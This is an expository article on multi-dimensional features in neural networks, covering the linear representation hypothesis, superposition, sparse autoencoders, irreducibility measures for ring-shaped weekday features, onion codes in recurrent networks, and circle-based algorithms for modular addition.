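# Multi-dimensional features in neural networks and the limits of one-direction feature models

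## Features as directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A multi-dimensional feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents jointly with two or more coordinates, so that the property's values form a flat figure or a curve instead of points along one line. The standard example is the days of the week, which lie in a ring in several language models. Such features matter to interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, because many of its methods assume that every concept has one direction of its own. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a network's internal state into parts, are one such method.

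### Reading and writing in the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking in a linear projection of the vector, computing something from it and adding the result back. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

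An activation vector is the value of that total at one layer and one token. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and it is a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the activation space. The layers interact with the stream only through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Individual coordinates are therefore not special, which is one reason to look at directions.

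Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation and a direction, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. With the activation (2, 1, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the reading is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Writing a feature means adding a multiple of a vector to the activation. Adding three times the same direction changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4, 5) and raises the reading from 2 to 5. The reading along (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first direction, is 5 both before and after this change.

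A model can write a feature along one vector and read it along another. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call these the "representation vector" and the "probe vector". Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These vectors overlap, so reading "cat" along (1, 0) would also pick up some of "happy". Reading along (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". To avoid this interference, each probe vector must be perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors.

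### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems assigned to single words. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this into a general statement about networks. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and an input on which the features take the values f₁, f₂ and so on has the activation

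x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. A large share of these papers justify their methods by assuming the hypothesis.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) separate two claims that the formula combines. The first is that every representation in a language model lies along a one-dimensional line. The second is that the model's state is a sparse sum of these representations, meaning that only a few of the many possible features are active on any given input. Engels and colleagues dispute the first claim but accept the second.

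Their work prompted Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 formulation, to clarify it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that it had conflated "features are one-dimensional" with "features behave linearly in the mathematical sense". He would now use "linear" only in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by adding their vectors and a feature grows stronger as its vector gets longer. A two-dimensional feature can meet both conditions. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, but that researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if features did not combine and scale in this way.

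*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports no consensus on the correct formulation of the hypothesis, and recent formal work still uses the one-dimensional version. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the hypothesis as f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the activation for input x, each column of the matrix A is the direction of one feature, and z(x) is a list of non-negative values, at most K of which are nonzero.

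Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. One well-established circular feature is enough to refute the strong hypothesis, but it is hard to imagine what would refute the weak one. Engels and colleagues accept that earlier work convincingly found one-dimensional features. It is still unclear how common multi-dimensional features are and whether networks compute with them.

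### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent far more features than that. Superposition lets the network store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

A 16-dimensional space can carry 32 features if their directions don't all have to be perpendicular. The first 16 features use unit vectors along the axes. The other 16 use vectors whose entries are all +1/4 or −1/4, with signs that follow the pattern of a Hadamard matrix, so they also have length 1. Vectors within each set are perpendicular to one another, and the dot product of a vector from one set with a vector from the other is +0.25 or −0.25.

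If one of the axis features is active with value 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, readings along the other axes give 0, and readings along the 16 new directions give 0.25 or −0.25. These small false readings are interference. Subtracting 0.25 from every reading and then setting negative results to zero with a rectified linear unit (ReLU) removes the interference and leaves the true feature at 0.75.

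But if four axis features are active at once, the readout along a new direction with +1/4 in those four coordinates is 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as if its own feature were present. Superposition works only while few features are active together, which is why the hypothesis includes sparsity. Overlaps are also smaller in higher dimensions. The same construction in 1,024 dimensions gives 2,048 directions with overlaps of about 0.03. If overlaps only have to stay below some small limit, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

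Elhage and colleagues saw small networks learn this in training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

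Recovering features from superposition depends heavily on a nonlinear step. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share a single dimension, one written as +1 and the other as −1. A ReLU readout makes a mistake only when both features are on, so its error vanishes as they become rare. No linear readout can account for more than half the variance of either feature. Garg and colleagues find a similar gap with many features. If at most k of m features are active, a suitable nonlinear method can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), while linear readouts need a number that grows almost as fast as k².

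A network could store planes in superposition as well as single directions, because many planes can also be nearly perpendicular to each other.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of mostly zero values, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

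z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the value of one latent, a unit of the SAE, and is never negative. The matching column of W_dec is the latent's atom, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its value. The SAE has many more latents than the activations have dimensions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Many papers call the latents "features", which blurs the difference between a property that the network represents and a unit trained in the hope of finding it.

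Training minimises a loss with two parts,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z),

where the squared distance measures the reconstruction error, S(z) is a penalty on active latents, and the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The common designs differ mainly in how they keep z sparse:

- An L1 SAE uses the sum of all latent values as S(z), which pushes most of them to zero but also shrinks the ones that should be large.
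- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, zeroes every value below a threshold that it learns for each latent, and its penalty counts the active latents without regard to their size.

A later variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of activations during training, so some tokens can use more latents than others. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

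In all these designs, each latent can only scale its contribution along one direction, its atom. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few atoms but has no term for whether those atoms match the directions the network itself uses. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering atoms everywhere, while revealing nothing about structure. A milder version is tiling, in which different latents cover different stretches of one curve.

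In practice, SAEs also miss a good deal of the information in activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Their fits also suggested that some error would remain even with more latents or longer training. One explanation they offered was that activations contain other kinds of structure, though noise would also leave some error.

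### Ways to look at activations and to change them

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along two of these directions gives a two-dimensional picture of a space with thousands of dimensions. This picture can mislead. Olah warned in the Anthropic update that what looks like noise in the later components may be essential to the true shape of the data.

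A linear probe is a direction that researchers fit to labelled activations so that its dot product with an activation predicts the label. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for black against white pieces were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "mine" against "yours" were right 99% of the time.

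A probe can show that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy all of an activation or only the part in some plane from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. If a prompt about Monday now gets the answer for Friday, the copied part carries the information about the day that later layers use.

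Steering changes an activation during a forward pass, usually by adding a multiple of some vector, and needs no second prompt. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of one SAE latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the Golden Gate Bridge. The best vector for steering may differ from the best one for a probe. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a layer copies information from the previous token into a new direction. One concept then has two directions, and a probe may learn the one that affects the output less.

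### The weekday question

A network could store the seven days of the week along one direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7. One dot product is then enough to recover the day, but Sunday and Monday, which are neighbours, end up farthest apart. It could instead use seven nearly perpendicular directions, one per day, but then all the days are about equally far apart and the order of the week is lost. A third option is to place the days in order at the corners of a regular heptagon in a plane, which takes only two coordinates and keeps Sunday next to Monday. If the corners are at distance 1 from the centre, the dot product is 0.62 for adjacent days and −0.90 for days three steps apart.

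These numbers are very different from the small overlaps of superposition, and they carry information about the calendar. But a ring alone does not prove that the network has a two-dimensional feature. The pentagon in the toy networks came from five separate one-dimensional features, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that the circle of months could also arise from one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues therefore count a feature as two-dimensional only if it cannot be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

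Finding one SAE latent for each day of the week doesn't show how the network represents the days. Seven such latents could exactly reconstruct seven separate directions that encode no relation between the days. They could also exactly reconstruct seven points arranged as a heptagon in a plane, which encodes the days' cyclic order, if each latent had a threshold high enough to stay inactive for the neighbouring days. The list of latents would look the same in both cases.

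## What makes a feature multi-dimensional

### A ring of weekdays, read one direction at a time

Take the heptagon of weekdays again, on a circle of radius 1 with Monday at angle 0. The day that comes k days after Monday then has the coordinates

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

This puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A probe along Monday's direction measures only the first coordinate, while one tilted 10 degrees towards Tuesday measures a weighted sum of both.

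| Probe | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along Monday's direction | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Tilted 10° towards Tuesday | 0.98 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.81 | −0.96 | −0.39 | 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the probe along Monday's direction picks out Monday. But it gives the same reading for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The tilted probe gives seven different readings, but their order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No direction gives the calendar order, because the reading along any direction rises on one side of the circle and falls on the other.

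Adding a single vector also can't move every day to the next. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and closer to Thursday than to any other day. The vector from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). In word embeddings, one gender vector works for many pairs of words, but here each pair of neighbouring days needs its own vector.

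What works for all seven days is a rotation by a seventh of a turn:

(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

This operation is linear, so a single weight matrix can do it. But each new coordinate depends on both old ones, so a layer that reads only one of the old coordinates can't compute the new ones.

### When a feature splits into parts

To test whether two coordinates belong together, Engels and colleagues first define a d-dimensional feature as a function f that maps each input in some subset of all inputs to a point in d-dimensional space. The feature is active on that subset. For example, a function that maps each integer token to its value is a one-dimensional feature, active only on integers. Some inputs are more common than others, so the points have a probability distribution.

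A feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift this cloud and then divide its coordinates into two groups, a and b, so that at least one of two conditions holds:

- The feature is separable, which means that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture, which means that its distribution is a weighted sum of two distributions that don't overlap, one of which lies entirely where b = 0.

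If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

A Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution is always separable. Even if its original coordinates are correlated, rotating them to line up with the distribution's long and short axes gives independent coordinates. These may not match familiar concepts. If people's heights and weights followed a correlated Gaussian distribution, each independent coordinate would be a blend of height and weight.

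Engels and colleagues use latitude and longitude as another example of a separable feature. Every place has both, so they always occur together, but knowing one does little to help predict the other. This is only roughly true of real places, because land covers the globe unevenly. Their example of a mixture is a one-hot code for dog breed, in which each breed has its own axis and only one axis is active at a time.

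A feature whose values are spread evenly around a circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates depend on each other however the circle is rotated. On a unit circle, if one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0, and if one is 0, the other must be 1 or −1. The feature is also not a mixture, because a straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points, and together those points have zero probability.

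Not every ring passes this test. If a network placed the four seasons at the corners of a square, a rotation could move the corners to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the seasons are equally common, the two coordinates are then independent, so the ring consists of two yes-or-no features.

The weekdays are a harder case, because seven tokens give seven points and not a full circle. Engels and colleagues write the mixture condition as

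p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, and δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0. The p(a, b) on the right has to be a different distribution from the one on the left, or the equation would force every point onto b = 0. Read this way, the formula makes any finite set of points a mixture. For the heptagon of weekdays, draw a line that touches it only at Monday and let b be the distance from that line. Monday has b = 0 and a weight of 1/7, and the other six days make up the rest. An appendix to the paper points the same way, since it asks for a feature that fills its plane with no region where probability is concentrated. Seven sharp points don't do that.

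The paper also describes a mixture in words, as a case where a and b are never active at the same time. This condition is stricter because every point must lie on one of two perpendicular lines. Two lines can pass through at most four corners of a heptagon, so the weekdays come out as irreducible. The pentagon from the toy networks also comes out as irreducible, because five rays don't fit on two perpendicular lines, even though it represents five separate features that rarely occurred together. The verbal version therefore gives the intended answer for the heptagon but not the pentagon, while the formula does the reverse.

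### Two measures of reducibility

Clouds of real activations are noisy and never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no definitions with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Here I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits that one group of coordinates gives about the other. Its minimum over all rotations is zero for a separable feature. In two dimensions, Engels and colleagues estimate this minimum by trying 1,000 angles. At each angle, they count the points in each cell of a 40-by-40 grid and calculate the mutual information from the counts.

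For ideal shapes, one can calculate the index directly. The square of seasons has an index of 0. The heptagon of weekdays, with all days equally common, has an index of 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to specify the day. For a perfect continuous circle, the mutual information is infinite because one coordinate determines the other exactly except for its sign. But an estimate from a grid is always finite and depends on the cell size.

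The ε-mixture index measures how much of the cloud fits in a narrow straight band:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The vector v and the number c define a line. The square root is the typical distance of the points from that line, and the band extends ε times that distance on either side. The index is the largest share of points that any such band can contain. A higher value means the feature is more like a mixture.

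Suppose points are spread uniformly on a circle of radius 1, and ε is 0.1. If the line passes through the centre, the typical distance is 0.71, so the band extends 0.071 to each side and contains (2/π) arcsin(0.071), or about 0.045, of the points. A band near the edge contains many more, because the circle runs almost parallel to it there. The band contains the most points when the line is 0.89 from the centre. It then extends 0.11 to each side, so that its outer edge just touches the circle, and contains about 0.22 of the points. The index of the circle is therefore about 0.22.

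For the heptagon, a band around a line through two corners contains 2/7 of the points, or about 29%, however narrow it is, and at ε = 0.1 no band contains three corners. By this calculation, a perfect heptagon is more of a mixture than a perfect circle. In tests on synthetic clouds, Engels and colleagues took 18% of points inside the band as a sign that a feature was probably not a mixture, and 26% as a sign that it probably was. By that standard, a perfect heptagon would wrongly count as a probable mixture.

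Weekday activations in real models are more spread out than seven exact points. The ones Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 scored lower on this index than typical groups of SAE latents. They note that values between the days would lower the score further, but whether such values exist in language models is disputed.

Both scores also depend on the angles between feature directions. Suppose two independent one-dimensional features each take values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the network writes them along directions 60 degrees apart. Their sums fill a parallelogram, and no rotation makes the two coordinates independent. The pair therefore counts as one irreducible feature, although stretching the plane until the two directions are perpendicular would make it separable.

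Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about a representation should specify which changes of coordinates leave it true. A feature that lies in a plane still lies in a plane after any invertible linear change, but such a change can stretch a circle into an ellipse. It can also make an irreducible feature reducible, as the parallelogram shows. In superposition, the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, which keeps the distortion small.

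A more basic limit is that the definitions describe only how the points are distributed, not what the network does with them. Engels and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also considered a computational definition, based on whether a representation can be split without changing the model's accuracy on a set of tasks. They did not make it their main definition because it needs a specific set of prompts, so it can't be used to search a model for features without knowing in advance what to look for.

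### Planes in superposition

With these definitions, Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis for features of several dimensions. An activation is then

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each fᵢ is now an irreducible feature with a few coordinates, and the matrix Vᵢ, which has one column per coordinate, maps the feature into the activation space. As in the one-dimensional version, only a few features are active at once. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces never exceeds some small δ. Features must also be statistically independent on the inputs where they are active together.

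A two-dimensional feature can always be written as a sum of two one-dimensional ones, so every activation that fits the new hypothesis also fits the old one. The new hypothesis is stricter because of its independence condition. The two coordinates of the weekday ring must form a single feature under this condition because each constrains the other, whereas they could count as two features under the old hypothesis.

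The same condition can also merge features that we would rather count separately. If a model has one direction for rain and another for umbrellas, and both tend to be strong in the same texts, the two are not independent. They then count as one two-dimensional feature unless some rotation makes them independent. Features of real text are probably correlated in many such ways. Engels and colleagues call their evidence for the hypothesis preliminary.

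They also show that there is room for a very large number of such subspaces. If each feature has at most r dimensions, a d-dimensional space can hold at least

(1/r) exp(C d δ² / r²)

of them, where C is a constant. The proof starts from a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors and bundles them into groups of r. If single vectors overlap by at most δ, the subspaces overlap by at most rδ/(1 − rδ). With overlaps of 0.01 between vectors, for example, planes overlap by about 0.02 at most.

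The number still grows exponentially with d, but going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. If the true capacity is close to this lower bound, a network can represent far more features by giving each one as few dimensions as possible. Engels and colleagues also prove an upper bound, but it is exponentially larger, so it is unknown how much an extra dimension reduces capacity.

### Linear, but not one-dimensional

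The weekday ring does not fit the one-dimensional hypothesis, but it can still be linear in the mathematical sense Olah adopted in the Anthropic update. His two conditions, addition and scaling, restrict the shapes such a feature can take.

For addition, it is enough that the ring's subspace is nearly perpendicular to the other features' subspaces, though Olah notes that the strict requirement is more complicated.

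Under scaling, a longer vector means a stronger feature, so each point on the ring lies on a ray from zero. Moving outward along Tuesday's ray represents Tuesday more strongly, and only changing the angle gives a different day. As the strength falls to zero, the ring shrinks to a single point.

If the centre of the ring is at zero, these rays lie in one plane, where the angle gives the day and the length gives the strength. But the seven days may also share a component, such as a direction for weekday names in general. Day k with strength s then has the coordinates

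s · (1, cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

At s = 1, this is a ring of radius 1 at height 1, and at s = 0.5 it has radius 0.5 and height 0.5. The rings for all strengths together form a cone with its tip at zero. Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component of a group of latents was usually an intensity direction and that the ring appeared in the second and third. They suggest that a cone best describes the whole. If so, the "circle" of weekdays is a three-dimensional cone viewed along its axis.

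A model can represent different features together by adding their vectors, but this doesn't work for two values of the same multi-dimensional feature. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a ring centred at zero, Monday plus Wednesday equals about 1.25 times Tuesday, so a layer that reads the angle would respond as if to a strong Tuesday. Using a separate direction for each day would avoid this problem. A ring is therefore better suited to concepts that take one value at a time.

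Olah considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's strength up to some noise. He left open whether to include it, partly because he was unsure how to formalise it. When features are nearly perpendicular, the condition follows from addition and scaling, but for neighbouring points on a curve, whose directions overlap heavily, it would be an additional requirement.

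On this account, earlier results with probes and steering remain valid. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so Olah compares it to a one-dimensional feature locked onto one point of the ring. A researcher who looks for a Tuesday direction will find one. But no ray is special, and a continuous ring has infinitely many of them.

The paper by Engels and colleagues first appeared as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and the final title replaces "Linear" with "One-Dimensionally Linear". In a footnote to a later version, they accept Olah's distinction and explain that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

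Yao and colleagues support the same distinction by arguing that an invertible linear map preserves planes as well as lines, so linearity does not favour one dimension. Usage is still divided, however, and the survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles as non-linear representations, alongside a code from recurrent networks that also fails Olah's conditions.

### A code that is not linear

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe that code in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and store all information about earlier tokens in one state vector. The task was to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The state vectors had between 48 and 1,024 entries, and even the smallest networks repeated 95% of the sequences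 without error.

The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and an assignment of its dimensions to positions. They then replaced the part for some positions with values from another sequence and checked whether the output changed only in those positions. This always worked with 1,024 dimensions, worked 91% of the time with 512, and never worked with 48 or 64. Subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens succeeded 97% of the time with 256 dimensions and 54% with 128, but only 1% with 48 or 64.

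The smallest networks learned to encode a symbol's position in the length of its vector. A symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, but its vector is shorter the later it comes in the sequence. In a simplified version with two symbols, a might have the direction (1, 0) and c the direction (0, 1), with lengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the first three positions. The sequence a, c, a then has the state (1.01, 0.1), and c, a, a has the state (0.11, 1). The digits of the first coordinate show where a occurs. Checking whether a is in third place requires isolating the hundredths digit, which no linear function can do.

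The network recovers the sequence by peeling off one vector at a time, so Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation. The longest vector dominates the state and determines the first output. The network then receives this output as its next input and removes the corresponding vector from the state, so the next-longest vector dominates.

To test this account, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. They replaced a symbol by adding the difference between the new and old vectors, scaled for that position. This changed the output as intended 83% of the time in networks with 48 dimensions and 87% in those with 64. A control with the scaling parameters fixed reached only 21%. They also trained probes on the 64-dimensional networks. Linear and non-linear probes that decoded the whole sequence at once failed, but probes that removed each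 symbol before decoding the next succeeded.

The same replacement also worked about 95% of the time in the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position. This may be because the learned scales can approximate the way those networks store tokens. The replacement's success is therefore not enough to show that a network uses an onion code. The failure of the subspace tests and ordinary probes is stronger evidence of one.

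The state of such a network is still a sum of vectors, so the onion code meets Olah's addition condition, but it fails the scaling condition. Shrinking the vector for "a in first place" to a tenth of its length produces the vector for "a in second place". Because length encodes position, it can't also encode strength, and vectors of different lengths along a single ray represent different positions. Garg and colleagues treat linear storage and linear access as separate claims, and in their terms an idealised onion code has linear storage without linear access.

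It is unclear how much this matters for language models. The code lets a network retrieve tokens only in order, and it appeared only in the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in transformers, but they suspect it could occur there because large language models also have to fit very many features into a comparatively small residual stream.

### Some features or all of them

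How much a ring or an onion code counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on how strong a version of the hypothesis is meant. Lewis Smith introduced the distinction Lee and colleagues use between the weak and strong versions in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, thought there was good support for the weak version, which says that some or many features have their own directions. He thought the strong version was much more speculative and probably false.

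In the strong version, as he words it, "all (or the vast majority of)" features are directions, so even a dozen ring-shaped features would not refute it. Testing it would require knowing what share of a model's features have several dimensions.

The answer matters for some AI safety proposals. Smith points to the idea of listing every feature of a model and checking whether each one is safe, which makes sense only if the strong version holds. Irreducible features of the kind that Engels and colleagues describe would complicate the list, but it could still include them as subspaces instead of directions. Features stored in an onion code would not fit on the list, because one direction would represent a different feature at each length.

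Smith also separates the claim that features are directions from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Even if a network represented everything with directions, one of them might hold something like a loop counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows the rest of the program.

More features are not always better, even when each one is understandable. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. An SAE with too many latents might learn nine, one for each combination, which would obscure the fact that the model represents colour and shape separately. If all combinations are equally common, the coloured shapes are separable, in Engels and colleagues' terms, into a colour part and a shape part, each of which is a mixture. None of the nine latents would show this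 separation or that the parts are mixtures.

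## Small networks whose multi-dimensional features are understood

A feature can meet the definitions of Engels and colleagues even if the network doesn't compute with it. Whether a network computes with a multi-dimensional feature is easiest to check in a small network trained on a single task, because researchers know the rule behind the data and can inspect every weight. The best-studied tasks are addition that wraps around like a clock, analysed since 2022, and predicting sequences from a source with hidden states, analysed since 2024.

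### A ring that appears during training

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by some number P. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. Similarly, if Monday is 0, four days after Saturday (5) is Wednesday (2). A network that learns this task starts with a random vector, or embedding, for each of the P numbers, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

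Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied such tasks to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. They plotted a transformer's embeddings along the first two principal components at several stages of training, and a ring appeared as the network began to generalise.

Their explanation starts with ordinary addition, in a simplified network that adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 give the same vector, so a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will get 5 + 9 right without having seen it. One dimension is enough for this task. For modular addition, the same network arranged its embeddings in a circle, where 0 is next to P − 1.

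### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network does with the ring. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers, and found that it relied on five circles. On each of them, the number a has the coordinates

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/113

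The frequency k is the number of steps around the circle from one number to the next. The five frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To add b to a, the network rotates a's point by b's angle. Write α for wa and β for wb. The point for a is cos α times (1, 0) plus sin α times (0, 1). A rotation by β moves (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β) and (0, 1) to (−sin β, cos β), so it moves the point for a to

cos α (cos β, sin β) + sin α (−sin β, cos β)

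This point is at the angle α + β, so its coordinates must be

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 can be computed on a circle with frequency 1, where 5 is at 257.1 degrees, or (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, or (−0.90, −0.43). The first coordinate of the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22. The second is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 lies. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, a full turn plus 102.9. A full turn leads back to the same point, so adding the angles also reduces the sum modulo 7.

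The network then gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, by taking the dot product of this point with the point for c. In the example, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero. But with 113 numbers on a circle, the right answer's neighbours score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. Using several frequencies solves this problem, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. Modulo 7, there are three different frequencies, and if the network adds up the scores from all three, the right answer gets 3 and every other number gets −0.5.

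As with the weekday ring, neither coordinate is enough by itself. The first is −0.22 for both 5 and 2, but 5 + 4 = 2 and 2 + 4 = 6. The same holds for any other axes. Along a direction at angle θ, the reading for the sum is

cos(α + β − θ) = cos(α − θ) cos β − sin(α − θ) sin β

which depends on a's reading along that direction and also on its reading at right angles to it. The variable in the calculation is the angle, and the formula needs both coordinates to work with it.

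Nanda and colleagues found this formula in the network's neurons. Along the direction that the network uses for the cosine at frequency 14, the neurons' combined activity was close to 44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β, whose weights are nearly equal and opposite, as the identity requires. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, should carry the whole calculation. Keeping only the part of the neurons' activity along these directions halved the loss, while removing that part raised the loss from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

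It is less clear whether these circles are one feature or five. The number a fixes the angle on all five circles, so no two are statistically independent, and they would form one ten-dimensional feature under the definition from the previous section. But the network mostly processes them separately. A single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity for 433 of its 512 neurons, and the neurons for each frequency affect the answer only through the sine and cosine at that frequency. The circles would be five two-dimensional features under a definition based on computation.

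### The clock and the pizza

Rotation requires the network to multiply a's coordinates by b's. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and studied what happens when multiplication is harder. They compared two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had standard attention, which moves information between tokens using weights that depend on the tokens. This gives the network a way to multiply. The other had constant attention weights, so it could only add the two embeddings and pass the result to a layer of ReLU neurons.

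Both networks learned circles, but the one with constant attention used them differently. Its algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza, starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), at 231.4 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 462.9 degrees, which is the same as 102.9 degrees, the angle of the answer, 2. The numbers 0 and 2 have the same sum modulo 7, but their midpoint is at 51.4 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling that angle also gives 102.9 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the plane divides into pairs of opposite slices, one pair for each answer.

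To treat opposite points alike, the network can use absolute values, which are easy for ReLU neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A simple version of the algorithm turns the midpoint (x, y) into

( |x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 )

which roughly doubles the angle. For (−0.56, −0.70), this gives (−0.14, 0.79), at about 100 degrees, and the closest number is 2. The circuits that Zhong and colleagues found in a trained network were similar but more complicated. The pizza needs both coordinates too, because the first alone would again confuse different answers.

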